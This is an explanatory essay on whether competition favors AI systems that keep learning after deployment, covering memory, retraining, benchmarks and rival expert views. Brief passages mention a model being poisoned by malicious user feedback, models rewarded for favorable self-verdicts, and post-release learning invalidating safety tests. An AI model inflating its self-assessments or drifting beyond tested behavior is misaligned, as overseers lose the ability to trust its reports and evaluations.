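# Does competition favor AI models that keep learning after deployment?

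## What can change in a deployed model, and what selection would mean

Continual learning means persistently updating an AI system while it is in use. Most language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do little of it. A company trains a model, releases it and replaces it some months later, and the model itself normally doesn't change in between. Researchers and companies disagree about whether this arrangement will last. A product that learns its customer's habits ought to be worth more than one that doesn't retain them, and if so, competition between developers should push successive models toward learning during use. Whether it does depends on what can change in a system after release, and on what it would mean for a market to select one kind of system over another.

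### How developers train, freeze and replace a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them. Each weight sets how strongly one of the network's simple processing units acts on another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the network's guesses at the next word are close to random. The training program shifts the weights slightly to make "right", "around" or "back" more likely, and repeats this process over millions of sentences. The model keeps the adjusted weights but no copy of the sentences.

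The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the field for policymakers, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. Pre-training then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller chosen dataset, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. They then build the model into a product, as with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and release it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers don't repeat the process whenever a fact changes.

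While a released model is deployed, or doing work for users, its weights normally stay fixed. Engineers call such a model frozen. To answer a request, the computer uses the weights and the text in front of it to calculate a likely next word, then the one after that. This calculation doesn't change the weights, and neither does a user's praise or correction. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, treats this as partly a safeguard, because if every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could teach it racism, and well-meaning ones would probably undo some of its original training.

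The text of a conversation affects the model's answers only until the session ends. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that each session starts without the text of earlier ones. A company may still keep the transcript and train a later model on it, so a chat can affect a future model's weights even though it doesn't change the current model's.

New models seldom start from nothing. OpenAI uses its own models to generate some of its training material, and many developers use distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers also update systems between major releases by fine-tuning them further or giving them access to databases of recent facts. "Frozen" therefore describes a particular version of a model. A developer may replace the weights behind a product without changing the product's name.

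### What counts as continual learning

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of essays by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, defines a continual learner as an agent that "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it act over many steps, for instance by editing files or searching the web. An agent either meets this definition of a continual learner or doesn't, but continual learners vary in how effective they are. An effective one updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently from those updates, and keeps the abilities it already had.

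Persistence also comes in degrees. A lesson only has to last as long as it is useful, so an agent that spent months on one job in a single session could qualify, even if somebody deleted the session at the end. Subramani and colleagues distinguish this kind of loss, where a fresh session returns the agent to its earlier state, from loss caused by a new update overwriting an old ability.

The definition is deliberately broad. A file of project notes that an agent rereads every morning satisfies it, so by this standard products that learn continually are already on sale. Others use the term more narrowly. Transformer describes learning as, at its core, a change of weights, and Chase (2026) observes in *Continual learning for AI agents* that most discussions of the subject concern weights alone. Some of the dispute is therefore about words, since two people can agree on every fact about a product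 with frozen weights and good notes and still disagree about whether it learns. The broad sense is more useful for a question about competition, because customers pay for the improvement and have little reason to care whether it comes from new weights or from notes.

An agent has five parts that can carry an update: weights, context window, external memory, scaffold and tools.

Updating a model's weights means training it further. An insurance firm might fine-tune a general model on ten years of its claim letters so that it drafts new ones in the firm's style. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less computation than retraining all the weights, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set. Transformer compares the result to a cookbook with sticky notes, which can amend the book but can't turn it into a manual on another subject. A company can also keep retraining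 a model as people use it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has updated its model from users' work as often as every five hours. Some research systems use test-time training, which changes part of the weights while the model is processing a task.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. If a user opens a chat with "answer in Portuguese and keep it short", the model can follow that instruction in later replies. Adapting to what is in the window without changing the weights is called in-context learning. Windows have become very large. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, no longer a current model, could already hold about 25 novels' worth of text. But long contexts require more computation, and *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that performance falls as contexts grow.

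External memory consists of notes, documents or skill files that an agent stores and reads again in later sessions. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food; ChatGPT may take that into account when the user later asks what to have for lunch. OpenAI admits that its early version of the feature was like talking to someone who had taken a few notes and forgotten everything else. The notes also went out of date, as a reminder about a July trip does by August. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has drawn on past chats to curate the memories automatically. A stored note has no effect until the system copies it into the context window, so an agent can have a large memory that rarely affects the model's output.

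The scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent keeps promising refunds before checking the order. An engineer can add a step that looks up the order before the model drafts a reply. This improves every later conversation without changing the model. Agents can do some of this engineering too. Chase describes a method called Meta-Harness, in which the system saves logs of an agent working through a batch of tasks, and a coding agent reads them and suggests changes to the harness code.

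Tools let an agent act on the outside world or get information from it. Connecting a scheduling assistant to the office calendar updates its tools. An agent also updates its tools when it writes a small program to read one supplier's odd invoices and saves it for next month. Bad tools persist too, and Subramani and colleagues warn that they can make an agent permanently worse.

Developers rarely update a model's weights from each day's use, even though weights seem the natural place to store lasting skills. A large part of the reason is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. Many of the same weights contribute to different abilities, such as French and arithmetic. Training on new material changes those weights to reduce error on that material, and ordinary training does nothing to protect what they did before. Researchers have known of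 the effect since 1989, and it still occurs in large models. The most common remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new. Another is to penalize large changes to the weights or to the network's earlier behavior. Both reduce forgetting but don't eliminate it.

Learning outside the weights can also lose information. Dorovatas and colleagues argue that a store of notes either grows without limit or needs compressing, which risks losing something important, and that a small trainable memory network attached to a frozen model can itself forget. They also doubt that a frozen core can cope when users' needs or the surrounding world change fundamentally. They propose combining fast learning through memory with infrequent, careful updates to the main model.

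### One customer, many users, the next release

The same five parts can carry lessons of very different reach.

Some learning stays within one customer's deployment. An agent at a hospital may learn that the pharmacy closes early on Fridays and that one consultant never opens attachments. Local knowledge like this is what an agent must know about one customer's work that the developer could not have trained in beforehand. Products mostly store it as text. Claude Code, for example, loads instructions the user has written in a CLAUDE.md file and notes Claude has made from the user's corrections. According to Chase, each user, team or organization commonly has its own context of this sort. Each user could in theory have a separate set of weights, but people who train models for an agent mostly train one model for the whole agent.

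Pooled learning spreads experience more widely, because the developer trains one shared model on the experience of many users and then gives all of them the updated version. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic asks consumers for permission to train on their chats and coding sessions, and keeps the data for five years if they agree and 30 days if they do not. By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' inputs or outputs, so what its models encounter inside companies mostly stays out of the pool. The hospital's agent, for example, will have to learn about the pharmacy while working at the hospital.

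Finally, a developer can change anything between releases, including the data, the training recipe, and the size of the network. The developer can also train the new release on pooled conversations. Customers get the improvement without having taught the system anything. A new release may handle tax law much better than the last one, but it will still lack local details such as when the pharmacy closes.

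### The conditions for selection

The claim that competition "favors" adaptive models borrows from the theory of natural selection, which applies only under certain conditions. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* takes these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals in a population vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the traits that made the difference. The conditions do not require genes, and Boudry and Friederich accept that many product markets meet them. Dan Hendrycks had already applied them to AI agents in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which lists "adaptable" among the qualities that would help an agent propagate. This assumption is reasonable, but Hendrycks offers no measurement to support it.

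To apply the conditions, we first have to decide what the individuals are. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models, and the lines of models descended from them, as the individuals. In its account, training resembles the growth of an organism, and selection happens afterwards, when people copy a finished model, keep it in service, distill it into a successor or abandon it. By the same reasoning, what an agent learns while deployed is part of its individual life. Selection for learning would mean that agents that learn while deployed leave more successors than agents that don't.

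Deployed AI systems vary in what they carry over from use. A developer can rent a bare model that keeps nothing from one request to the next, while ChatGPT saves memories, Claude Code keeps notes, and Cursor retrains its model.

Some models succeed more than others because users choose which subscription to buy, companies choose which model to build on, and developers choose which of their model lines to continue. Competition selects for adaptation only if these choices favor more adaptive products *because* they adapt. If an adaptive product wins on price or raw ability, its success is not evidence of selection for adaptation.

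Models inherit architecture, data and training recipes from earlier models, and sometimes the weights themselves. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and traced family trees from parent models to fine-tuned descendants. Models in the same family tended to share more traits. The measurements came from metadata and the models' description pages, so they are better evidence about licenses and languages than about how the models behave. The repository has since passed three million models, most of them derived from a few originals, according to *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026). Models can also pass on information through memory files, since plain-text notes can outlast the model that wrote them and a successor can read them as soon as it is deployed. For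 selection, though, it matters whether the successor also keeps notes, and that depends on the product's design.

The existing mathematics does not settle whether adaptive lines would outcompete frozen ones. *Task Ecologies* assumes in its selection model that every line stays frozen while in use, and leaves weights that change from task to task for later work.

A trend toward adaptive products would not by itself show selection, because developers also redesign their products deliberately and copy one another. If five rivals all added memory in the same month, the average product would adapt more even if no customers switched. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses an equation that separates the effect of selection from that of redesign. Competition may still prompt the redesign, since developers try to anticipate what buyers will want.

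There are three views on where this leads, and Transformer quotes people close to each. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel regards the inability to learn on the job as a major bottleneck to general intelligence, so whoever removes it would gain a large advantage. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects the continued scaling of existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. On this view, written memory and frequent new models are enough. Others expect cost, safety and law to favor models that stay fixed, partly because, as the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos, the safety tests a model passed before release may no longer be valid if it keeps learning afterward.

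## The view that learning on the job is the missing capability

Some researchers and commentators think language models already know enough for much office work but fall short because they don't improve with practice. Dwarkesh Patel made this case in two essays, published in June and December 2025.

### Why practice matters

The June essay, from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), starts with the perhaps one hundred hours Patel had spent building small language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help draft essays. These are short, self-contained tasks done entirely in language, so they ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. The larger problem was that the results did not improve. A human editor who hears that a clip was dull chooses a better one next time. Patel could keep rewording his instructions to the model, but he found no way to give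 it feedback that lasted.

Patel argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they repeat a task, and less because of raw intelligence. Models can do some of this within a session. When Patel co-wrote essays with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but its suggestions improved after he rewrote them. The next session started without any of that understanding. Somebody who lost each day's experience overnight could still complete many tasks, but would make a poor employee. So Patel concluded that models couldn't fill most jobs, and guessed that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. But Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him he thought that even if progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to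 automate them within five years.

Patel argues that written lessons can't replace learning on the job. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by giving each student a single attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them, tries to play and also fails. Patel argues that no set of instructions would ever produce a saxophonist. He had seen a similar problem in Claude Code, which would sometimes undo a hard-won optimization after summarizing a long session, because the summary left out the reason for the optimization.

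The analogy fits some kinds of knowledge better than others. One sentence can convey a hospital pharmacy's closing time, but an editor's sense of what will hold an audience is much harder to put into words. Patel acknowledges that summaries work better in software engineering, where much of the work is already text.

### Skills that a developer can't train in advance

By late 2025, developers were paying a supply chain of companies to build practice environments where models learned, through reinforcement learning, to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) takes this spending as evidence for his view. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, drilling them in Excel beforehand is pointless. If they won't, he argues, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not close. He loosely defines AGI as AI that can automate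 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

Patel agrees that it is cheaper to teach a model to use common tools such as browsers once, during training, than to teach it again at every company. But he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to the company. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because her lab prepares slides in its own way, and a custom training run for that lab's macrophages, then another for its next small task, would cost more than it saved. He says that no predefined set of skills could automate even a single job.

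The example doesn't establish a claim that strong, because it depends on the cost of a custom training run, which would fall a lot if a model could set up the run itself. But it does show why a more capable general model might still be a poor substitute for someone who has worked in the lab for a year.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed call a more theoretical version of this idea the big world hypothesis. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton describes the world as massively more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. Every agent therefore has to use rough approximations. The approximation that works best in one part of the world will work badly in another, so an agent has to keep adjusting to where it is.

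On this view, developers can't remove the need for learning after release by adding more data beforehand. Sutton calls synthetic data, which developers generate by computer when human text runs short, a big mistake because the program that generates it is tiny compared with the world. He told the investors interviewing him that he couldn't learn from such a program what was going on in their minds. One of them, Sonya Huang, objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation with good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators and kept correcting them against the real world, and that he would rather have the agent make the corrections.

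Javed has a related complaint about pooled learning. He accepts Cursor's retrained models as real examples of continual learning, but says a customer who wants to teach such a model something specific has to compete with what 100,000 other people want to teach it. He and Sutton, who have founded a company on these ideas, want an agent's weights to keep changing as it works. The big world hypothesis supports a weaker conclusion, that *something* in the system must change after release, and updating notes might provide much of that change. To argue for changing the weights, Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. He doubts that a system could relearn anything so basic through context alone.

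Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel on the podcast in November 2025. He said that people rely on continual learning because they lack a huge amount of knowledge to begin with.

### What copies could learn together

Employees can't easily transfer what they learn to one another. Patel's most ambitious claim is that AI models could avoid this limit by merging what all their copies learn. If a company deployed 1,000 copies of an agent for a month, together they would gather about 83 years of experience. If the company could merge that experience, every copy would start the second month with all of its lessons. Patel thinks a model learning this way across every occupation might become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms. His December essay describes a procedure that the researcher Beren Millidge suggested, in which specialized agents send what they learn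 on the job to a central model, which distills it in batches.

The figure of 83 years is an upper limit, because copies that do similar work learn many of the same things. Patel expects each of the first 1,000 consulting agents to learn a great deal and each of the next 1,000 to learn less, perhaps along a power law. If, for illustration, useful experience grew with the square root of the number of copies, 1,000 copies would together gain a little over two and a half years of experience in a month, which is still far more than one person could.

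The copies also work their months in parallel, so none has seen how a two-month project turns out or tried a lesson from the first month in the second. Some of the 83 years of experience would be of no use elsewhere, such as knowing how one lab stains its slides. Merging would help most with skills that many customers need, but a developer can most easily train those same skills before release.

### How models score on long-term memory

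*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, worth ten points each, using tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, which includes recalling the name of someone met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to a standard that colleagues discussed earlier in the week.

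Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, point out that memory is the only one of the ten abilities on which both models score zero. They compare the models to people with amnesia. They expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps, but they think this one needs a breakthrough, perhaps as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. Memory accounts for only 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lost, so the case for singling it out depends on Khoja and Hiscott's judgment of how hard each gap is to close.

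A zero also seems severe for products that could already store a grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues call very long context windows and searchable document stores "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a missing ability. Discounting workarounds makes sense in a test of cognition, but a customer may be content with one. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

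Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so evidence on the models of 2026 has to come from other tests. One is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists carrying lessons from one level to the next among the abilities the games test, and equates this with continual learning. Scores rose very quickly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and about 20 times GPT-5.5's score for GPT-5.6. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that GPT-6 Astra then reached 62.7%, and that a harness from OpenAI that improved its memory raised this by 37 points, to 99.9%. Forrester judges that self-learning has arrived "for one session", which is close to what Patel noticed while co-writing essays but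 falls short of the six months he was asking for.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to employment. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 job roles. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same role, and the later ones draw on information, preferences and methods from the earlier ones. The agents kept their notes and skill files between assignments, but their weights stayed frozen. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and one retry after a failed attempt. These figures understate what the agents could do, because an agent had to pass each assignment to unlock the next. An agent that failed the first assignment also lost credit for the other four, whether it had learned poorly or the work itself was too hard.

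### AI research as a reason to build learners

Subramani and colleagues describe a motive for developers to pursue this capability that doesn't depend on outside customers. AI companies want agents that can do AI research, and human researchers get better at it through years of practice. An experienced researcher can learn from a failed experiment which assumption was wrong, what the early warning looked like, and what to try first next time. Agents collectively accumulate research experience much faster than any person, but Subramani and colleagues judged that this had not made them as good as capable humans at carrying a project from start to finish. Developers can tell an agent to keep a research log and review its predictions, but getting it to pick out the important lessons and absorb them remains an unsolved problem.

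The motive could also reinforce itself, because agents that got better at AI research could improve how they themselves learn after release.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether experience helps agents with small research problems. Five agents worked through sequences of three to five related machine-learning tasks, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind noisy data, usually with 30 minutes per task. The agents either kept their session history and files from task to task or started afresh each time, and their weights stayed fixed in both conditions.

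Experience made all five agents faster. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, agents scored an average of 24 points higher on a 100-point scale with their history than without it. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, did slightly worse on average with their history. Qin and colleagues also gave agents relevant lessons from earlier tasks, which changed how they began and what they tried but didn't consistently improve the final result. Most comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, and a half-hour task leaves little room for the judgment that researchers develop over years. Still, the speed alone would be worth paying for in a company that runs thousands of experiments. The results give less support to the idea that saved experience makes an agent a better researcher.

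Patel doubts that developers can use automated research to reach continual learning. He finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn will discover the algorithm that people have failed to find for decades. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* replies that automated researchers wouldn't need to learn well themselves. They would only have to write code and analyze results fast enough that the remaining 5 to 15 years of ordinary research would take one to three.

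### From useful to selected

The argument so far is that learning would be useful. Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment, adds the economic claim that agents that can learn would have a large advantage over those that can't. That advantage would affect which systems survive only if several things happened in turn.

Suppose an accounting firm tries two agents that cost the same and start out equally good. After three months, one needs less checking because it has learned which clients send late invoices and how the senior partner likes reports to look. The firm keeps that one. Its developer earns more, invests the money in the same product line and builds the next model to learn the same way. Other developers lose customers or copy the design, so the conditions for selection hold.

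The example assumes that both agents have the same price and starting ability. If learning made the agent much more expensive to run, or if a rival's newer model did better work on its first day than the learner did after three months, the firm could reasonably choose the agent that doesn't learn. The firm also has to keep both agents long enough to notice the difference. Some of these difficulties don't arise in AI research, because the developer is its own customer and can see the benefit directly.

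Patel expects enormous demand once the ability exists. A company can't easily tell whether a person is any good before hiring them, but it could deploy another copy of an agent that had already worked well, and the new copy could read the company's messages and files in minutes. Yet he doesn't expect the first developer with continual learning to dominate the market. He thinks the first version will be partial, and that rivals will work out how it functions by using it and soon build their own. Earlier advantages that people expected to compound, such as data from chat users, did little to reduce competition between the leading companies. If he is right, competition would spread the ability through the industry, largely by imitation.

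### A gap of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the June essay in a reply printed beneath it, including that learning on the job is very useful. He rejected the idea that people learn in a way that reinforcement learning can't resemble. His best guess is that a person at work mostly notices that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague says so, and adjusts. A developer could train a model on the same signals. Greenblatt thinks this works worse for current models because they are less reliable at judging whether they have done well (self-verification), especially once training rewards them for reaching a favorable verdict, and because they learn less from each experience (sample efficiency). Both weaknesses are matters of degree, and models were improving on them.

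Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature. If a model could run such a training loop itself, a custom run for one lab, such as one for the biologist's slides, might become cheap enough to be worthwhile. Greenblatt added that for most useful tasks something other than learning was holding models back. In software engineering at the time, models couldn't match a person given three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting over many steps.

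He also estimated that a human lifetime of thought takes roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, equivalent to more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much from each experience as the best human learners, with no more computation than a brain uses, existing computers could make it vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt thinks developers will probably automate AI research before they reach that point, by using much more data and computation than a person needs.

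The reader who answered Patel in December suggested that a company's agents could together learn a skill sooner than people do, even though each agent might need 1,000 times as much data as a person. With tens of thousands of copies at work, the group could notice a weakness, build training exercises for it and retrain the shared model. The reader made an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Local knowledge raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because only one lab prepares its slides in exactly that way.

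If Greenblatt is right, competition should reward many small improvements to memory and retraining. Patel's June essay predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once developers solve continual learning, though he expected imperfect versions to come first. By December he was comparing continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving since. He and Greenblatt therefore largely agree on how the ability will arrive, but they differ more on how much models can do before it does.

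Revenue provides a partial test of that disagreement. In December 2025 Patel argued that if models were as capable as human knowledge workers, companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on them, and that actual revenue was about four orders of magnitude too low. Revenue at the leading AI companies had nonetheless grown at historically fast rates that year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Programming is the clearest example of a use that became valuable without human-like learning. Patel exempts it from his complaint that models add little value, and describes giving Claude Code a vague specification and getting a working application ten minutes later. So developers can build a large business without solving the problem he describes, though their sales don't show how much more customers would pay for an agent that learned.

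Newer models have also taken on more kinds of paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The Decoder reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months, with Anthropic's Fable 5 achieving the higher score. This is evidence against the idea that models will stay of little use outside programming until they learn on the job. It conflicts less with Patel's claim about whole jobs, because a client usually writes down what a freelancer needs to know, while an employee has to pick up much of it along the way.

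## The view that written memory and frequent new models are enough

Several of Patel's critics accept that customers will pay for agents that learn, but doubt that the learning has to happen in the model's weights. Suppose an agent writes down what it learns about a workplace, and its developer replaces its model with a better one every few months. The customer's agent then knows more and works better each quarter, even though no model changes after it is deployed. In that case, competition would reward developers for releasing new models often and building agents that take good notes.

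### More context and better models

Nathan Lambert (2025) replied to Patel in August with *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks language models won't learn continually the way humans do, but that systems built on them obviously will learn. ChatGPT's memory feature had already become much better for him, and he expected the more powerful models of the next 18 months to make it seem magical, because language models are very good at working out what someone wants from hints. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, had also made in-context learning more powerful. He therefore recommends more context and more computing power. He calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers from an easier route. He expects somebody to solve it eventually, but thinks the solution will produce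 a new type of AI and that progress on existing systems doesn't depend on it.

He also isn't sure the public should want it. Transformer quotes his worry that a fast, personalized feedback loop into a company's AI system could turn out the way social media feeds did. A detailed memory file could create a similar loop, so the worry applies to adaptation in general.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, had already answered Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He argued that even if models kept roughly their existing abilities and never gained continual learning, they would still transform the economy, because people would redesign their work to suit what the models could do. For example, a firm that passes on its rules by word of mouth could start writing them down.

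Mowshowitz went further in *AI 155 Welcome to Recursive Self Improvement* (February 2026), where he compares agents to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes. He objects to calling this fake continual learning, because he thinks that if it works, it is continual learning. He agrees that learning in the weights, done properly, would be a big advance, but he sees notes mostly as a substitute for it.

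He also argues that frequent releases favor written notes over changes to a model's weights. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two months after Opus 4.5. Suppose an insurer had spent those two months training Opus 4.5's weights on its own claims. Changes to one network's weights generally can't be copied into a different network, so the insurer would have to repeat the training on Opus 4.6 or stay one model behind. A file of notes would work with Opus 4.6 on the first day. The insurer could reuse its training data, so its disadvantage would be the added expense and delay, which depend on how long each model stays current. Mowshowitz expected skill files and context to solve continual learning well enough, and expected this to be clear before the end of 2026.

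Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy, made a similar argument the same month and added a technical reason to think that context can substitute for new weights. Most language models are transformers, networks that read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network stores a key, used to compute how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Hammond argues that as the cache grows, the model behaves *as if* its weights had changed, even though they stay fixed.

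An attention layer, the part of a transformer that uses the cache, can produce the same answer as a step of training without changing its weights. Suppose a prompt gives two pairs of numbers, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and the task is to predict what goes with 5. A simplified attention layer multiplies 5 by each earlier input to measure how strongly they match, multiplies each result by the answer that went with that input, and adds the results to get (5 × 1 × 3) + (5 × 2 × 6) = 75. It then scales the total by a factor fixed in training, say 0.2, and gets 15. A separate model with a single weight, starting at zero, can instead be trained on the same two pairs. One step of ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.2 sets the weight to 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3, and the model's answer for 5 is 3 × 5 = 15.

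Researchers have proved related results for real transformers, which are more complicated. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends a proof that context acts on one part of a transformer like a change to that part's weights. The extended version covers every position in the text and deeper layers. It doesn't show that context can imitate every change that training could make, and the effect disappears when the context does. Hammond expects that attempts to make the effect last will use a second network to turn the cache into a small change to the weights. The developer can then test the updated model against the old one.

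But he doubts that this offers much benefit while companies keep releasing smarter models every few months. Relying on context also avoids some of the privacy problems of training a model on its users' data.

### A lesson from an unrelated project

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, changed his mind about continual learning after using two coding agents, one running Opus 4.6 and the other OpenAI's Codex 5.3. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* (2026) reprints much of his account. When Ball gave Opus 4.6 a complex project, it searched his computer for similar work that he or his agents had done. In an example he describes as typical, it found that an otherwise unrelated project from two months earlier had run into trouble because a dataset needed an extra preparation step before it would work with a certain tool. The new plan used the same tool, so the agent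 said it would allow for that step.

A software engineer picks up this kind of insight over weeks or months of work, and Ball struggled to see why it shouldn't count as learning on the job. It had required no architectural change or breakthrough.

The example is stronger than a remembered preference would be, because the agent had to recognize that an old difficulty was relevant to a new plan. Still, it is one user's impression, and Ball didn't compare the agent's work with and without the old files. Programming also suits this method unusually well because programmers leave behind code, error messages and records of changes. A salesperson who learns to handle a difficult client over the phone may leave nothing for an agent to search.

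Ball thought the models noticed more partly because they were smarter. If so, a customer can get more out of the same files just by switching to a smarter model. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run a simulated vending machine business, saw something similar. According to Mowshowitz, it called Opus 4.6 the first model it had seen use memory intelligently, because the model went back to its own notes to check which suppliers had been good.

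### How an agent could leave itself lessons

Ball's agent had to find its lesson in old work. With *prosaic continual learning*, an idea set out in 2026, an agent could deliberately record lessons for later use. The approach is prosaic because it needs only long context windows and good notes, not a theoretical breakthrough.

The agent does a task and gathers perhaps as much as a dozen novels' worth of information, all of which fits in its context window. When it finishes, it writes two kinds of text. Memories are short notes that every later session should start with, such as the fact that a company prefers to communicate in German, or the location of a folder. Documentation is a much longer account of what the agent did and learned, which it saves to disk. The next day, a fresh instance of the model starts work with the memories already in its window, and it opens the documentation when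 it needs more detail.

Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, has proposed an even simpler version, in which all useful feedback goes into one instruction file and any section that gets long becomes a separate skill file. He recommends stopping at those two levels, with no fine-tuning.

Existing products work roughly like this, but often badly, because writing a good memory is difficult. The agent has to separate what it learned on the job from what was already in its weights, which a fresh instance would also have. It also has to predict how the next instance will respond to the notes it writes. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory stored many irrelevant facts, and some models keep bringing up notes that have no bearing on the conversation.

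Developers could use reinforcement learning to train models to do this better. Ordinarily, the training program scores a model on the task it has just finished. Here it would wait until the model had written its notes, give those notes to new instances, and score the new instances on further tasks. In its simplest form the reward would be

R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n − λL

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the later instances, L is the length of the memories in tokens, and λ sets how heavily length counts. Suppose 1,000 tokens of memories lead to an average score of 80 points, and 5,000 tokens lead to 82. If every thousand tokens costs one point, the short version earns 79 and the long one 77, so training favors the short one.

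The choice of later tasks determines which kinds of notes training rewards. Most later tasks would be similar to the original, like the various tasks one employee does for a company, which rewards advice that carries over. A few would be very different, which penalizes notes that apply too broadly. The note "always answer in German" would help at a company that prefers German but do harm elsewhere, whereas "this company prefers German" would be harmless elsewhere if the next instance understood it. An occasional exact repeat would teach the model that saving a whole solution is sometimes worthwhile. The proposed mix, offered as a guess, is 89% similar tasks, 10% dissimilar and 1% identical.

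The same procedure would train models to read notes as well as write them and, if run over a long series of tasks, to correct old ones. It would take a lot of computation, because scoring one set of notes means running several more tasks. The penalty for length might also lead models to write in a dense shorthand that people find hard to read. The proposal is a sketch and included no experiment, and the measured gains from memory come from other work.

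If developers train models to learn from notes, competition would still shape the weights, even though they don't change after release. Each new generation would be better at this, because developers would have selected for that ability before release.

### How long the window lasts

The proposal includes a calculation of how soon an agent would run out of room for memories. If the context window holds 1,000,000 tokens and 500,000 are set aside for the current task, 500,000 are left for memories. An agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories about each would fill that space in 50 days.

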